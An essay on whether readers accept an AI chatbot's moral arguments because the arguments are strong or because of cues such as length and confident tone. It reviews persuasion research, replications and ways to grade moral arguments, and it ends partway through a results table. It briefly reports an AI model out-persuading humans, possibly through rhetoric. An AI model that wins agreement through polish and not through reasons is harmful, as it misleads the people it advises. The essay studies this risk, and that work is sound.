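# Do People Accept an AI's Moral Arguments for Their Strength or for Peripheral Cues?

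## Two routes to a changed mind

Some people change their minds after reading a chatbot's arguments about a moral question. Suppose a man has decided to report a colleague for padding an expense claim, and describes the case to a chatbot before he sends the email. The chatbot replies with four smooth paragraphs, concluding that he should talk to the colleague first because the sum is small, the claim may be an honest mistake, and he can still report it next week but can't take back a report. After reading the reply, he decides to wait.

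He may have changed his mind because he weighed the reasons. He saw that he could still report after a conversation, but that reporting first would rule the conversation out, and this argument would have persuaded him even in a quick note from his sister. Or the reasons may have had little effect, and he may have taken the answer's length, readability and confident tone as signs that it was right. The two cases look the same from the outside because in both he moves from "report" to "wait".

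The difference matters to anyone who treats human agreement as a sign that an AI judges well. If readers respond to polish, a system could win the same agreement for the opposite conclusion. Research on policy questions gives some support to this worry. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's reasoning model o3 try to talk a listener into one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to disclose. o3 did no better than chance when the listener was a program that responded only to relevant information and o3 had to find out what the program knew and wanted. With human listeners, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders, most clearly when it could see what the listeners knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues suggest that rhetoric may have contributed to this success.

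Acceptance is movement of a person's moral judgment toward the conclusion the AI argued for. Argument strength is how well the stated reasons support that conclusion, apart from their wording and from who gives them (how to measure it is in dispute). A peripheral cue is a feature that moves a reader's judgment without the reader weighing the reasons. Length, a confident tone, and fluency (how easy a text is to read and take in) can all be peripheral cues. A reader may also show deference, which means giving weight to the fact that an adviser recommends something, apart from any reasons offered. If the chatbot had written only "talk to him first", that would have been a bare recommendation, which is advice without a reason, and a man who waited because of it would have been showing deference.

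### How much the reader thinks

The best-known theory of the difference is the elaboration likelihood model, which the American social psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed from the late 1970s onwards. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) reports that nearly every variable researchers had studied increased persuasion in some situations, had no effect in others and reduced it in still others. Even an expert source sometimes made no difference or made a message less persuasive. To explain these mixed results, Petty and Cacioppo proposed that the effect of any such variable depends on how much the audience is thinking.

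They use "elaboration" to mean how much a reader thinks about the merits of the argument. A reader who elaborates reads the text carefully, recalls what he already knows, checks the stated reasons against it and forms an overall view from the result. The man with the expense claim might ask whether his colleague has made honest mistakes before, or whether a friendly warning would give a dishonest colleague time to alter the receipts. Neither thought appears in the chatbot's reply. According to the theory, persuasion depends mostly on the thoughts readers add themselves and less on how much of the text they remember.

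Elaboration is also different from mental effort in general. Someone might spend ten minutes working out whether a chatbot has any motive to mislead him, conclude that it has none, and accept its advice. Petty and Cacioppo would not count this as elaboration, because none of the effort goes into assessing the merits of the advice.

Elaboration requires both motivation and ability. Motivation rises when the issue affects readers personally or when they are responsible for the decision. It also varies between people, and psychologists call the stable tendency to enjoy effortful thinking "need for cognition". Ability depends on things like background knowledge, freedom from distraction and whether the text is comprehensible. A reader who cares deeply about a question but cannot follow the argument has to rely on something simpler, such as the speaker's reputation.

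Petty and Cacioppo treat elaboration as a continuum, from giving the reasons no thought to scrutinising every one, with a route to persuasion corresponding to each end. People on the central route are persuaded by weighing the reasons, while those on the peripheral route rely on cues and do little weighing. Petty and Cacioppo assume that people on both routes generally want to hold correct opinions, and that someone who relies on cues is often trying to be right with less effort. This is sensible, since nobody has time to examine every message. But they expect opinions formed by the central route to last longer, resist counterargument better and predict behaviour more reliably, because the reader has connected the new conclusion to other beliefs.

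Central-route thinking can still be biased. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective elaboration, in which a person tries to find the truth, from biased elaboration, in which a motive or one-sided knowledge favours one kind of thought. A couple choosing between banks for a mortgage can be fairly objective because they only want the best loan, but parents deciding whether their children are delinquents will find that harder. The man with the expense claim may think carefully about the chatbot's reasons and still produce only thoughts that favour waiting, because he dreads a row at work.

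The same feature can affect readers in different ways. Suppose the chatbot's reply sounds very confident. A tired reader may take that confidence as a cue that the reply is probably right. A reader who has learned over months that this chatbot hedges when it is unsure could treat its confidence as evidence and weigh it like any other argument. A confident opening might also bias a close reader toward looking for support and overlooking objections, or change how much he thinks in the first place. So researchers can't list features that are always cues, and they need an experiment to find out whether length or tone is acting as one.

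### A test of the two routes

Petty and Cacioppo propose that cues matter relatively less as people scrutinize arguments more closely. Experimenters can test this by measuring two effects. The strength effect is how much more a strong argument moves judgments than a weak one for the same conclusion, with other features equal. The cue effect is how much more a text moves judgments when a cue is added and its reasons stay the same. If the theory is right, the strength effect should grow and the cue effect should shrink as scrutiny increases.

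The first prediction is based on the idea that a reader who barely thinks about a text cannot tell good reasons from bad ones, so the two versions should move him by similar amounts. When he thinks more, the strong version prompts agreement and becomes more persuasive, while the weak version prompts objections and becomes less persuasive. Distraction should narrow this difference. According to Simply Psychology's reference article *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, distraction usually makes a strong message less persuasive because it blocks favourable thoughts, while moderate distraction can make a weak message more persuasive by interrupting silent counterarguments. That second result would be hard to explain if people simply absorbed what they heard.

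To measure the strength effect properly, an experimenter needs matched arguments, which are texts that differ in argument strength but are alike in conclusion, length, fluency and confidence. Without them, the experimenter can mistake the effect of a cue for the effect of strength. An influential early experiment had this problem because it varied the number of arguments, which can itself act as a cue. Chaiken (1980) gave people a message containing two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Among people with a high stake in the issue, six arguments changed opinions more than two did, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Among those with a low stake, the likable speaker changed opinions more, and the number of arguments made no difference.

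Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) pointed out in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* that both groups may have relied on cues, though different ones. A listener can notice that a speaker has many arguments without thinking about any of them, and may simply want to be on the side that has more. So the difference between the groups may not show the trade-off, even though one group seems to weigh reasons and the other to rely on a cue.

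Their own experiment removed the difficulty by holding the number of arguments fixed. They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the new chancellor was collecting proposals for policy changes, and played each of them one version of a recorded argument that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before graduating. The students believed they were helping to rate the recordings for broadcast quality. The same man read every version.

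The experiment varied when the changes would happen, the supposed source of the recording and the strength of its arguments. Half of the students heard that the changes would come the following year, so that the exam would affect them, and half that they would come ten years later, after the students had left. Some believed that the recording drew on a report by a class at a local high school, others that it drew on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor. The strong arguments cited data, for example that exams had reversed a decline in standardised test scores at other universities. The weak arguments relied on quotations, opinion and anecdote, for example that a friend of the author had sat such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Each version developed eight arguments at equal length, and readers in a pretest had found the two versions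 equally easy to follow.

The standardised scores below show the eight groups' attitudes, with higher numbers meaning more support for the exam. Students who heard no recording scored −0.18.

| Arguments and source | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Strong, high-school class | 0.61 | −0.12 |
| Weak, Carnegie Commission | −0.38 | 0.25 |
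| Weak, high-school class | −0.58 | −0.64 |

Averaged over the two sources, the effect of argument strength was about 1.1 among students whom the exam would affect and about 0.3 among the others. The effect of the prestigious source was about 0.1 among the affected students and about 0.7 among the others. The theory predicts this crossover, and most later work on the two routes uses some version of this design.

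Each group had only about 18 students, and the change in the cue effect was only just statistically significant. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an exam they might have to sit differed reliably from the students who heard nothing. Students who heard weak arguments from the high-school class were less favourable than the control group, though not reliably so. Part of the strength effect may therefore come from weak arguments putting people off, so a large strength effect does not by itself show that the strong arguments persuaded anyone.

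For the strong version, Petty and colleagues picked arguments that had prompted mainly favourable thoughts in a pretest. The pretest measured how an audience reacted to the arguments, which may not match how well they support the conclusion. The strong version also contained statistics, and a lazy listener could treat their presence as a cue. The results count somewhat against the statistics having worked this way, because such a cue should have had the most effect on the students with nothing at stake, and among them the difference between the versions was small and unreliable.

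Students who heard the strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 on an 11-point scale, against 4.9 among those who heard the weak ones. Naming the Carnegie Commission as the source instead of the high-school class raised the same rating only from 5.7 to 6.8. The arguments therefore affected the students' view of the speaker more than the source's label did. If readers of AI advice respond the same way, their trust in a chatbot will partly result from the arguments it has given, and an experimenter who measures trust after the argument cannot treat it as a separate cause of acceptance.

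The crossover also appeared with printed advertisements. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann varied the quality of an advertisement's claims and whether its endorsers were sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The quality of the claims had more impact on readers with high involvement in the product, and the endorsers' celebrity status had more impact on readers with low involvement.

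Petty and Cacioppo returned to the number of arguments in 1984, this time varying it separately from quality. People received three or nine arguments, either strong or weak, on an issue of high or low personal relevance. According to Simply Psychology, only strong arguments persuaded people with a high stake, and extra weak ones did not help, whereas people with a low stake agreed more when they received more arguments, almost regardless of their quality. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, read the result as a sign that people were using a simple rule that long messages are more persuasive than short ones.

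This is perhaps the classic experiment most relevant to AI advice. A chatbot can produce nine considerations as easily as three. A reader with little at stake may be swayed by the six extra ones even if none of them is any good, and researchers comparing long AI answers with short ones would count that as persuasion by argument.

### Rivals to the two routes

Chaiken developed her results into her own theory, the heuristic-systematic model. In systematic processing, people closely examine what a message says, much as they do on the central route. In heuristic processing, they apply rules of thumb learned from experience, such as "experts can be trusted" or "length means strength". Heuristic processing is a narrower category than the peripheral route, which also includes changes that involve no rule, as when voters warm to a candidate because of the music in a commercial.

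The two theories agree about most experiments and are hard to tell apart in practice, but they differ about careful readers. Petty and Cacioppo expect cues to lose influence as scrutiny rises. In Chaiken's model, both kinds of processing can run at once and affect each other, and people think only until they feel confident enough. A man who goes through the chatbot's reasons one by one could also be moved by its assured tone, and the tone might affect how soon he stops checking. So a cue effect among careful readers would not show that they had ignored the reasons. To test whether they had, an experimenter has to measure the effect of argument strength in the same people.

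Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) denied that there are two routes. On their "unimodel", as Simply Psychology describes it, people always reason in the same way, from evidence to conclusion by if-then rules. "If an expert says so, it is probably true" has the same form as "if the exam raised test scores elsewhere, it will probably raise them here". The evidence varies in how hard it is to take in. Kruglanski and Thompson argued that the early experiments had made the cues short and simple and the arguments long and complicated, so people who were not trying very hard naturally used the cues. The exam experiment is open to this criticism. Its two sets of arguments were equally long, but the information about the source was only a brief remark, while the recording contained eight developed arguments.

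The unimodel, unlike the trade-off, predicts that long and demanding information about a source, such as an expert's résumé of several pages, should sway only people who are thinking hard, just as a complicated argument does. Kruglanski and Thompson argued that this happens, and that the difference between cues and arguments tends to disappear when both are equally long, complex and relevant. Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model reply that their theory never confined source information to the peripheral route. A tired patient might use a doctor's title as a shortcut, but read the same doctor's record carefully before major surgery.

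The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If any feature can be a cue, an argument or a bias on thinking, a researcher can choose its role after seeing the data. For example, Petty and colleagues mention an experiment in which rhetorical questions made uninvolved listeners think more about a message and disrupted the thinking of involved ones. That may well be true, but a researcher could fit nearly any result with rhetorical questions into that pattern. The reasoning can also become circular, because many researchers infer that readers were thinking hard from the fact that strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones, and hard thinking is supposed to explain that fact.

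Fixing the level of elaboration in advance avoids both problems. The exam experiment did this by varying the date of the reform, and the experimenters checked afterwards that students in the "next year" groups thought the exam more likely to be introduced while they were students. We don't need to settle whether persuasion involves one process or two to answer the question about AI and moral arguments. On either account, if a bad argument shifts a reader's judgment as much as a good one with matched wording, the reader is not responding to argument strength.

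### How the pattern has held up

Attempts to repeat the classic findings with larger samples have produced more modest results. The best-documented case involves a 1983 experiment by Cacioppo, Petty and Morris, which looked at need for cognition, or how much people enjoy thinking, instead of personal relevance. People who enjoy thinking distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments than people who do not. Many Labs 3, in which a group of laboratories ran the same set of replications, repeated the experiment with 2,365 participants in the laboratory.

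Participants found the strong arguments more compelling. Argument strength accounted for 3.3 percent of the variance, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.0 to 4.8, according to the project's report as quoted in FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications. That converts to a gap of a little over a third of a standard deviation. But the gap was not reliably larger among people high in need for cognition, and that interaction was the point of the original study.

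This gap is small compared with the one in the exam experiment, where the same conversion puts students' ratings of the strong and weak arguments more than a standard deviation apart. The comparison is rough because the materials and samples differ. But if readers barely distinguish two texts to begin with, there is little difference for the more thoughtful ones to notice.

Petty and Cacioppo responded by naming possible limitations of the replication. Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) tested some of these and obtained the original pattern with a revised procedure, but not with the one Many Labs 3 had used. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, repeated that comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. With the revised procedure, readers high in need for cognition responded more to argument quality, but the effect was small by the usual conventions and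 much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had estimated. Its f², the ratio of the variance an effect explains to the variance left unexplained, was 0.025, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.056.

The new data did not support the claim that the revised procedure works better than the one in Many Labs 3 (p = 0.135), and both of Luttrell and colleagues' estimates fell outside the new confidence intervals. Ebersole and colleagues still recommend using the revised procedure with large samples. Most likely, the interaction is real but much weaker than the early experiments suggested, and a faulty procedure contributed less to the failure in Many Labs 3 than critics supposed.

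Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis pooled 134 effects from experiments that varied both the strength of the arguments and how much people processed them. Simply Psychology reports that strong arguments had a larger advantage over weak ones under central than under peripheral processing, as the theory predicts, but it doesn't give the size of the difference. The pattern was weaker in studies that measured attitudes both before and after the message. This is a problem for research on moral advice, where the obvious way to measure acceptance is to ask for a judgment before and after showing the argument. Most of the evidence for the theory also comes from students who read or heard a single message about an invented proposal, and people may not respond to a question about loyalty to a colleague as they do to one about exams.

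Because the effects are small, a similar experiment on AI would need more participants than the 1981 study had to detect them reliably. If the interaction between argument strength and elaboration is about as large as the nine sites found, a standard power calculation shows that an experiment with 145 participants, the size of the 1981 study, would have slightly less than an even chance of detecting it. An 80 percent chance would require a little over 300 participants.

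## What makes a moral argument strong

Persuasion researchers usually decide which arguments are strong by testing them on people. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002), a Dutch study of Petty and Cacioppo's materials, quotes their definition: a message is strong if people told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if their thoughts are mostly unfavourable. The definition doesn't mention logic or truth, so an astrologer's advice would count as strong if people thought hard about it and mostly liked it.

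In one moral example, Dan has told his friend Nora in confidence that he has stopped taking the tablets that prevent his epileptic seizures. He swims alone in a lake every morning. Nora has asked him twice to stop these swims, or at least to tell the brother he lives with, and he has refused. Here are four arguments that Nora should tell the brother.

| Version | Argument |
|---|---|
| Sound | If Dan has a seizure in the water with nobody near, he will probably drown. His brother could swim with him. Dan may stop confiding in Nora, but that is a smaller loss than his life. So she should tell his brother. |
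| Equivocating | Nora promised to keep Dan's secret safe. But nothing about Dan is safe while he swims alone. She can keep her promise only by telling his brother, so she should tell him. |
| Irrelevant premise | Dan's brother is easy to talk to, and Nora sees him at work every Thursday. So she should tell him. |
| Omitted objection | If Dan has a seizure in the water with nobody near, he will probably drown. His brother could swim with him. So she should tell his brother. |

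(An experiment would also have to match the four for length and style.)

Under the persuasion definition, nobody can say which of these arguments are strong until a panel has read them. The panel would probably object to the irrelevant premise. The equivocating version, as written, is a play on words, because "safe" means "secret" in the first sentence and "out of danger" in the second. It might still do quite well, because anyone who thinks about it will think about Dan drowning, which is a good reason to tell his brother. Readers can supply that better argument themselves and credit the text with it.

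### The circularity objection

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe objected in 1990 that this definition makes the elaboration likelihood model empty. If a strong argument is just one that gets favourable thoughts from careful readers, the prediction that strong arguments will persuade those readers more can hardly fail. O'Keefe compared the finding to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. A researcher who found no difference could always say that her arguments had not really differed in strength.

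The natural reply is that researchers pretest the arguments on different people, as Petty and colleagues did for the exam experiment. The theory then predicts that a second group will react to the arguments in the same way, and that the difference between the effects of strong and weak arguments will shrink when that group has little at stake. These predictions can fail, as a similar one did in Many Labs 3. I think this reply works as a defence of the theory, provided that researchers accept a failure and don't blame the materials afterwards.

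Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, points out that a pretest shows only that a particular group found some arguments strong, not that it was right to. This matters little in a study of attitudes to exams, but a great deal in a study of whether people accept an AI's moral arguments for good reasons. If strong arguments are defined as the ones that appeal to thoughtful readers, then finding that people respond to strong arguments shows only that they like the same arguments as an earlier group of readers.

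A pretest also doesn't show what is wrong with the weak arguments. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) examined weak arguments from actual studies. Some cited a less attractive benefit than the strong arguments did, others cited a consequence irrelevant to the participants, and others cited an undesirable consequence, which in effect made them counterarguments. One of Petty and Cacioppo's weak arguments for the exam was that it would make students more anxious, which a student can reject without assessing any reasoning.

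### Standards that do not depend on an audience

The oldest alternative is to require a valid argument with plausible premises. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The equivocating version fails this standard, because a promise to keep a secret doesn't commit Nora to keeping Dan out of danger. But the sound version isn't valid either, because its premises could all be true even if Nora should keep her word. To be valid, it needs another premise, such as "people should break a promise of secrecy when that is the only way to prevent a likely death".

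The same premise makes the version with the omitted objection valid. Even the irrelevant version becomes valid if we add that people should share secrets with anyone who is easy to talk to. Since it's so easy to make an argument valid, nearly all the disagreement moves to whether the added premise is plausible. Validity also isn't enough to make an argument good. Hahn and Oaksford (2006) note in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* that "God exists, because God exists" is valid, but it should change nobody's mind. Most everyday arguments aren't valid, and that doesn't make them worse. For example, someone who hears a car engine running has a good reason to think there is a person in the car, although the car may be empty.

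Many argumentation theorists therefore use looser criteria. Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, describe a common set, in which a logically good argument has premises that are worth accepting, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to justify it. The irrelevant version fails because the brother's manner affects how easily Nora could tell him, not whether she should. The equivocating version fails for a similar reason once a reader settles on one meaning of "safe". The version that omits the objection gives a relevant reason, but that reason may not be sufficient, because the argument ignores what the disclosure would do to the friendship.

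"Enough" is vague, though. A reader who believes that adults may take whatever risks they like with their own lives will say that even the sound version falls short. Hoffmann and Catrambone propose the more modest aim of identifying arguments that are objectively bad, and offer eight criteria for doing so. That may be all an experimenter needs, because she can learn a lot from a weak version whose flaw she can name, even if philosophers still disagree about how good the strong version is.

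The criteria are easier to apply with critical questions, which are standard questions for each type of argument. For an argument from good consequences, a critic asks whether the action would really have those consequences and whether they are desirable. For an explanation, the critic asks whether another explanation is equally plausible. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, two judges put such questions to Petty and Cacioppo's 18 exam arguments. About 3 percent of the answers counted against the strong arguments and about 25 percent against the weak ones. The arguments classed as strong in the pretest were therefore also better by an independent standard.

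Ordinary readers may have noticed only part of the difference. In *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, Areni and Lutz (1988) had people rate the same materials. They rated the two sets differently on how desirable the claimed consequences were, but not on how likely they seemed. The Dutch judges found differences in both. The Dutch researchers then ran an experiment on 60 students at the University of Nijmegen, using strong and weak arguments that promised the same benefits and differed only in how well they supported those promises. In one weak argument, grades had risen after a university introduced the exam, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period.

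The weak arguments persuaded the students about as well as the strong ones, even when the exam would affect them. That result alone is weak evidence, because with 30 people reading each version, the study had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap as small as the one in Many Labs 3. More strikingly, only two of the 302 favourable or unfavourable thoughts the students listed concerned the planted flaws. People may notice a flaw without writing it down, but the result suggests that a lay panel could easily accept the equivocating argument about Nora.

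### Strength as a change in belief

Hahn and Oaksford offer an account that allows for degrees. They treat a reason as evidence for a claim and measure its strength by how far it should move a person's belief. The calculation uses Bayes' theorem, where C is the claim, E is the evidence, and P(C | E) is the probability of the claim given the evidence:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × (1 − P(C))]

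Suppose Nora thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Dan's brother could get him to stop swimming alone. She then learns that the brother once talked Dan into wearing a motorcycle helmet. She thinks this had a 60 percent chance of happening if Dan listens to his brother about such things, and a 20 percent chance if he doesn't. Her probability that the brother could get Dan to stop should then rise to 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 67 percent.

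A more sceptical friend who started at 10 percent should end at only 25 percent. The two still disagree about the claim, but they can agree about how strong the reason is, because both think the helmet story is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, is one way to measure a reason's strength separately from a person's starting confidence. If the ratio is one, the evidence should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

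Moral conclusions need more than probabilities, because a claim like "Nora should tell" is about what someone should do, not what will happen. For arguments about what to do, Hahn and Oaksford combine the probability of each outcome with its utility, meaning how good or bad it is. If legalising cannabis were equally likely to increase heroin use and reggae listening, the increase in heroin use would still be the better argument against it. In Dan's case, someone would have to decide how bad it is to break a promise compared with a given risk of death. Probability theory can't settle that, and some philosophers deny that breaking a promise is just another outcome to weigh.

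The account still works well for two of the flawed versions. Anyone could make the pun on "safe" whether or not Nora ought to tell, and the brother is just as easy to talk to either way, so neither should move a reader. The account is harder to apply to the version that omits the objection. Dan's danger is a real reason to tell, and a text that mentions only the danger could move a reader further than the sound version, which also mentions the cost to the friendship. A good Bayesian has to consider the evidence on both sides, and the shorter text is flawed because a reader may mistake it for the whole case.

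On the Bayesian account, the source of an argument also matters. In two studies reported by Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), the content of an argument and the reliability of its source had a multiplicative effect, so a better reason made more difference when it came from a more reliable source. It can therefore be rational to defer to a reliable adviser. To isolate the effect of the reasons, an experimenter has to keep the adviser the same.

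### Why moral arguments are harder to grade

A doctor who argues that a drug is safe may learn from later trials that she was wrong, but nothing comparable would settle Nora's question. If she keeps quiet and Dan swims safely for years, she may still have been wrong to take the chance. *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 moral scenarios with grading criteria written by philosophers, assumes that moral dilemmas can have several defensible answers. In one check, experts wrote high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 of the cases, and the two sets scored almost the same, at 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. With so few cases, the check could have missed a modest bias, but it suggests that people can write criteria for moral reasoning that don't simply reward one conclusion.

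Readers also disagree about premises. Hahn and Oaksford discuss the argument that abortion is bad because it kills a living human being, and killing a living human being is always bad. This argument is strong only for someone who already believes that a fetus is a living human being. The two friends in the helmet example differed only in where they started. In moral disputes people often disagree about the reasons too, and then they may not agree on which of two arguments is stronger. An experimenter can reduce this problem by using premises that nearly all her readers accept and putting the weak argument's flaw in the step from premises to conclusion.

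The strength of an argument is also separate from whether its conclusion is correct. Suppose Dan's doctor had told him he no longer needs the tablets, and Dan forgot to mention it. The sound argument would still have been a good one given what Nora knew, but its conclusion would be wrong. The pun on "safe" is a bad argument even if Nora should tell. Hahn observes that neither logic nor probability theory can establish whether the premises are true. So a reader who responds only to argument strength can still accept a false moral conclusion from an AI.

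### Judging the argument by its conclusion

Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is. In a 1983 experiment, Evans, Barston and Pollard gave people short logical arguments and asked whether the conclusions followed. People accepted 73 percent of the valid arguments and 41 percent of the invalid ones, so they paid some attention to logic. But they accepted 80 percent of the believable conclusions and 33 percent of the unbelievable ones, so believability made more difference than validity, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

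An experimenter studying moral arguments could mistake readers' prior opinions for sensitivity to reasons. Suppose most readers already think that Nora should tell the brother, and the experimenter compares good arguments for telling with bad arguments for silence. Readers who looked only at the conclusions would still favour the good arguments.

She therefore needs strong and weak arguments on both sides. A strong argument for silence might be that Nora could protect Dan without breaking her promise by offering to swim with him, and that if she betrays him now, he will hide the next danger from everyone. A weak one might be that Nora has always been good at keeping secrets. She can then compare the strong and weak arguments for each conclusion and average the two differences, which largely cancels out the appeal of either conclusion. She should also report the two differences separately,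 because readers may look harder for flaws in arguments they dislike.

### Who should rate strength

Raters can have belief bias too, so they should also see both sides. Philosophers are an obvious choice of raters, and they agree fairly well on narrow questions. When two experts checked whether AI responses met the criteria in *MoReBench*, their Cohen's kappa was 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were judging things like whether a response mentioned a particular consideration, which is much easier than judging how strong an argument is.

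The criteria are open to dispute. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that 44 percent of the philosophers' sets of criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised the AI models' scores by 18.4 points on average. When three leading models wrote their own criteria, they covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of what the philosophers had included and added many considerations the philosophers had left out. The coverage figures may overstate the models' ability, since an automated judge produced them and even a very small model scored 81.2 percent. Still, a philosopher's list clearly doesn't cover everything that matters in a case.

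Counting considerations is a poor measure of strength partly because longer answers have more chances to meet each criterion. *MoReBench* therefore also reports scores corrected for length. An experimenter who chose strong arguments by their uncorrected scores could end up choosing long ones, and length is one of the cues she is trying to rule out.

Experts agree less when they have to make an overall judgment. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two expert annotators read 180 pairs of legal arguments, each pair arguing the same side of the same case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, slightly better than chance. They were predicting persuasion, not assessing soundness, and arguments with planted flaws may be easier to tell apart. But Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024) also say, in *Are Large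 Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, that even experts are often inconsistent about argument quality.

Lay panels are cheaper and more like the people an AI will advise. They can tell an experimenter whether readers find the premises plausible and whether they notice a difference between the versions. Given the Nijmegen result, though, it would be unwise to let them decide whether an argument contains a subtle flaw.

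Language models can rate thousands of arguments, and Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found moderately high agreement between models and experts on most aspects of quality. Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 openly available models on 13,952 comparisons between arguments on 20 debate topics. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, reached a kappa of 0.493 with human judgments. That figure is hard to interpret because only one crowdworker judged each pair, so we don't know how well two humans would have agreed. Today's best models are well ahead of those tested and might do better. But a model's ratings of AI-written arguments may favor a prose style it shares with the model that wrote them, and high agreement between models would not rule that out.

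Ideally, philosophers would rate the arguments without knowing which versions contain planted flaws, and would also say what they think Nora should do. The most useful pairs of arguments would be those where philosophers who think she should keep Dan's secret and philosophers who think she should reveal it agree on which argument is stronger.

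## Experiments on moral arguments written by people

Grading moral arguments carefully is useful only if people's moral judgments depend on arguments. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt claimed in 2001 that they mostly don't. According to his social intuitionist model, someone who hears about an act feels almost at once that it is right or wrong, and reasons about it afterwards, mainly to defend that feeling. Haidt compared this reasoning to a lawyer gathering evidence for a case rather than a judge looking for the truth.

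Haidt's best-known example is a story about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who decide to have sex once. He and two colleagues wrote it so that the usual objections, such as the risk of pregnancy, would not apply. Many readers condemned the pair, and still did so when they couldn't give a reason that fitted the story. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding and attributes it to disgust. The evidence is open to challenge, because a reader can reasonably doubt that nobody was harmed, and someone who struggles to state a reason may still have one.

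*Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* points out that Haidt's model gives considerable weight to arguments from other people. Haidt thinks these work mainly by giving the listener a new intuition. For example, someone who thinks Nora should keep Dan's secret might change her mind when a friend describes the brother learning at the funeral that Nora knew. A flawed argument that evoked the same scene might persuade her just as well as a sound one.

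Haidt allows that people sometimes reason their way out of an intuition on their own, but mainly when the intuition is weak. If he is right, two minutes of thinking about a good argument should do little to change a disgusted reader's mind. The elaboration likelihood model instead predicts that the effect of argument strength will grow as the reader thinks more.

### The Julie and Mark experiment

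Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, used Haidt's story to test whether people respond to moral reasons. Their second experiment had 142 participants from a Harvard study pool. In the story, Julie and Mark are siblings and university students who have sex while on a summer holiday in France. She is taking birth control pills and he uses a condom. They enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and keep it secret, which makes them feel closer.

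Each participant then read one of two arguments defending the pair and judged how acceptable their behaviour was, either immediately or after two minutes to think. *Reflektování a usuzování v morálním rozhodování*, a Czech report by Herec, Sýkora and colleagues on an attempt to repeat the experiment, reprints both arguments in the original English.

The strong argument is that disgust at incest probably evolved because, for most of human history, sex between siblings could produce children who were less likely to survive. Julie and Mark used two kinds of contraception, so that reason for disgust doesn't apply to them. A reader's disgust therefore isn't enough to justify calling their behaviour wrong.

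The weak argument is that it makes sense for siblings to have sex because they have a loving relationship and sex is the ultimate expression of love. Its other claims are that there would be more love in the world if more siblings had sex, that siblings are sexually compatible, and that there is nothing wrong with trying something once.

The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one when they had the extra time, but argument strength made no difference among those who answered at once. The elaboration likelihood model predicts this pattern, and Paxton and colleagues found it with a story that Haidt had used to show how little reasons matter. The interaction between strength and time had a partial η² of 0.04, so it explained about 4 percent of the variance that the two factors had not already explained separately. With 142 participants, that corresponds to a p-value of roughly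 0.02, which is fairly weak evidence for a surprising result.

The two arguments also differ in tone as well as strength. The strong one uses the language of evolutionary biology and the weak one sounds flippant, so a reader could take the scientific tone as a sign of quality without following the reasoning. The delay counts somewhat against this explanation, since a peripheral cue should work at least as well on people who answer immediately. Length can't explain the result, because one argument has 115 words and the other 114.

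The arguments also differ in their conclusions. The strong argument's conclusion is only that disgust is not a sufficient reason to condemn Julie and Mark, while the weak one's is that they did nothing wrong. The weak argument also includes a recommendation that other siblings do the same, which many readers would find repellent, and some may have rated the pair more harshly in reaction. The arguments are therefore not matched, even though Paxton and colleagues made them almost equal in length.

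The weak argument is clearly weak by standards that don't depend on an audience. It uses "love" to mean first family affection and then sex, much as the argument about Nora uses "safe" in two senses. The strong argument is better, but it doesn't rule out other reasons to object. Even if disgust is a poor guide in this case, the secret could damage the family, or one of the siblings might later regret it. A reader who weighed the strong argument carefully could reasonably leave her rating unchanged.

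### Two attempts to repeat it

The Czech team eventually ran the experiment twice and published both studies in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022). They preregistered both, which means that they recorded their plans before collecting the data. For the first, they aimed for a sample that would give them a 90 percent chance of detecting an interaction three-quarters as large as the original one. After exclusions they had 347 students at Masaryk University in Brno, who read translations of the story and arguments on their phones after lectures. The students rated the behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and Herec and colleagues give these averages:

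| Argument | Answered at once | Answered after two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.52 | 2.37 |
| Weak | 2.37 | 2.23 |

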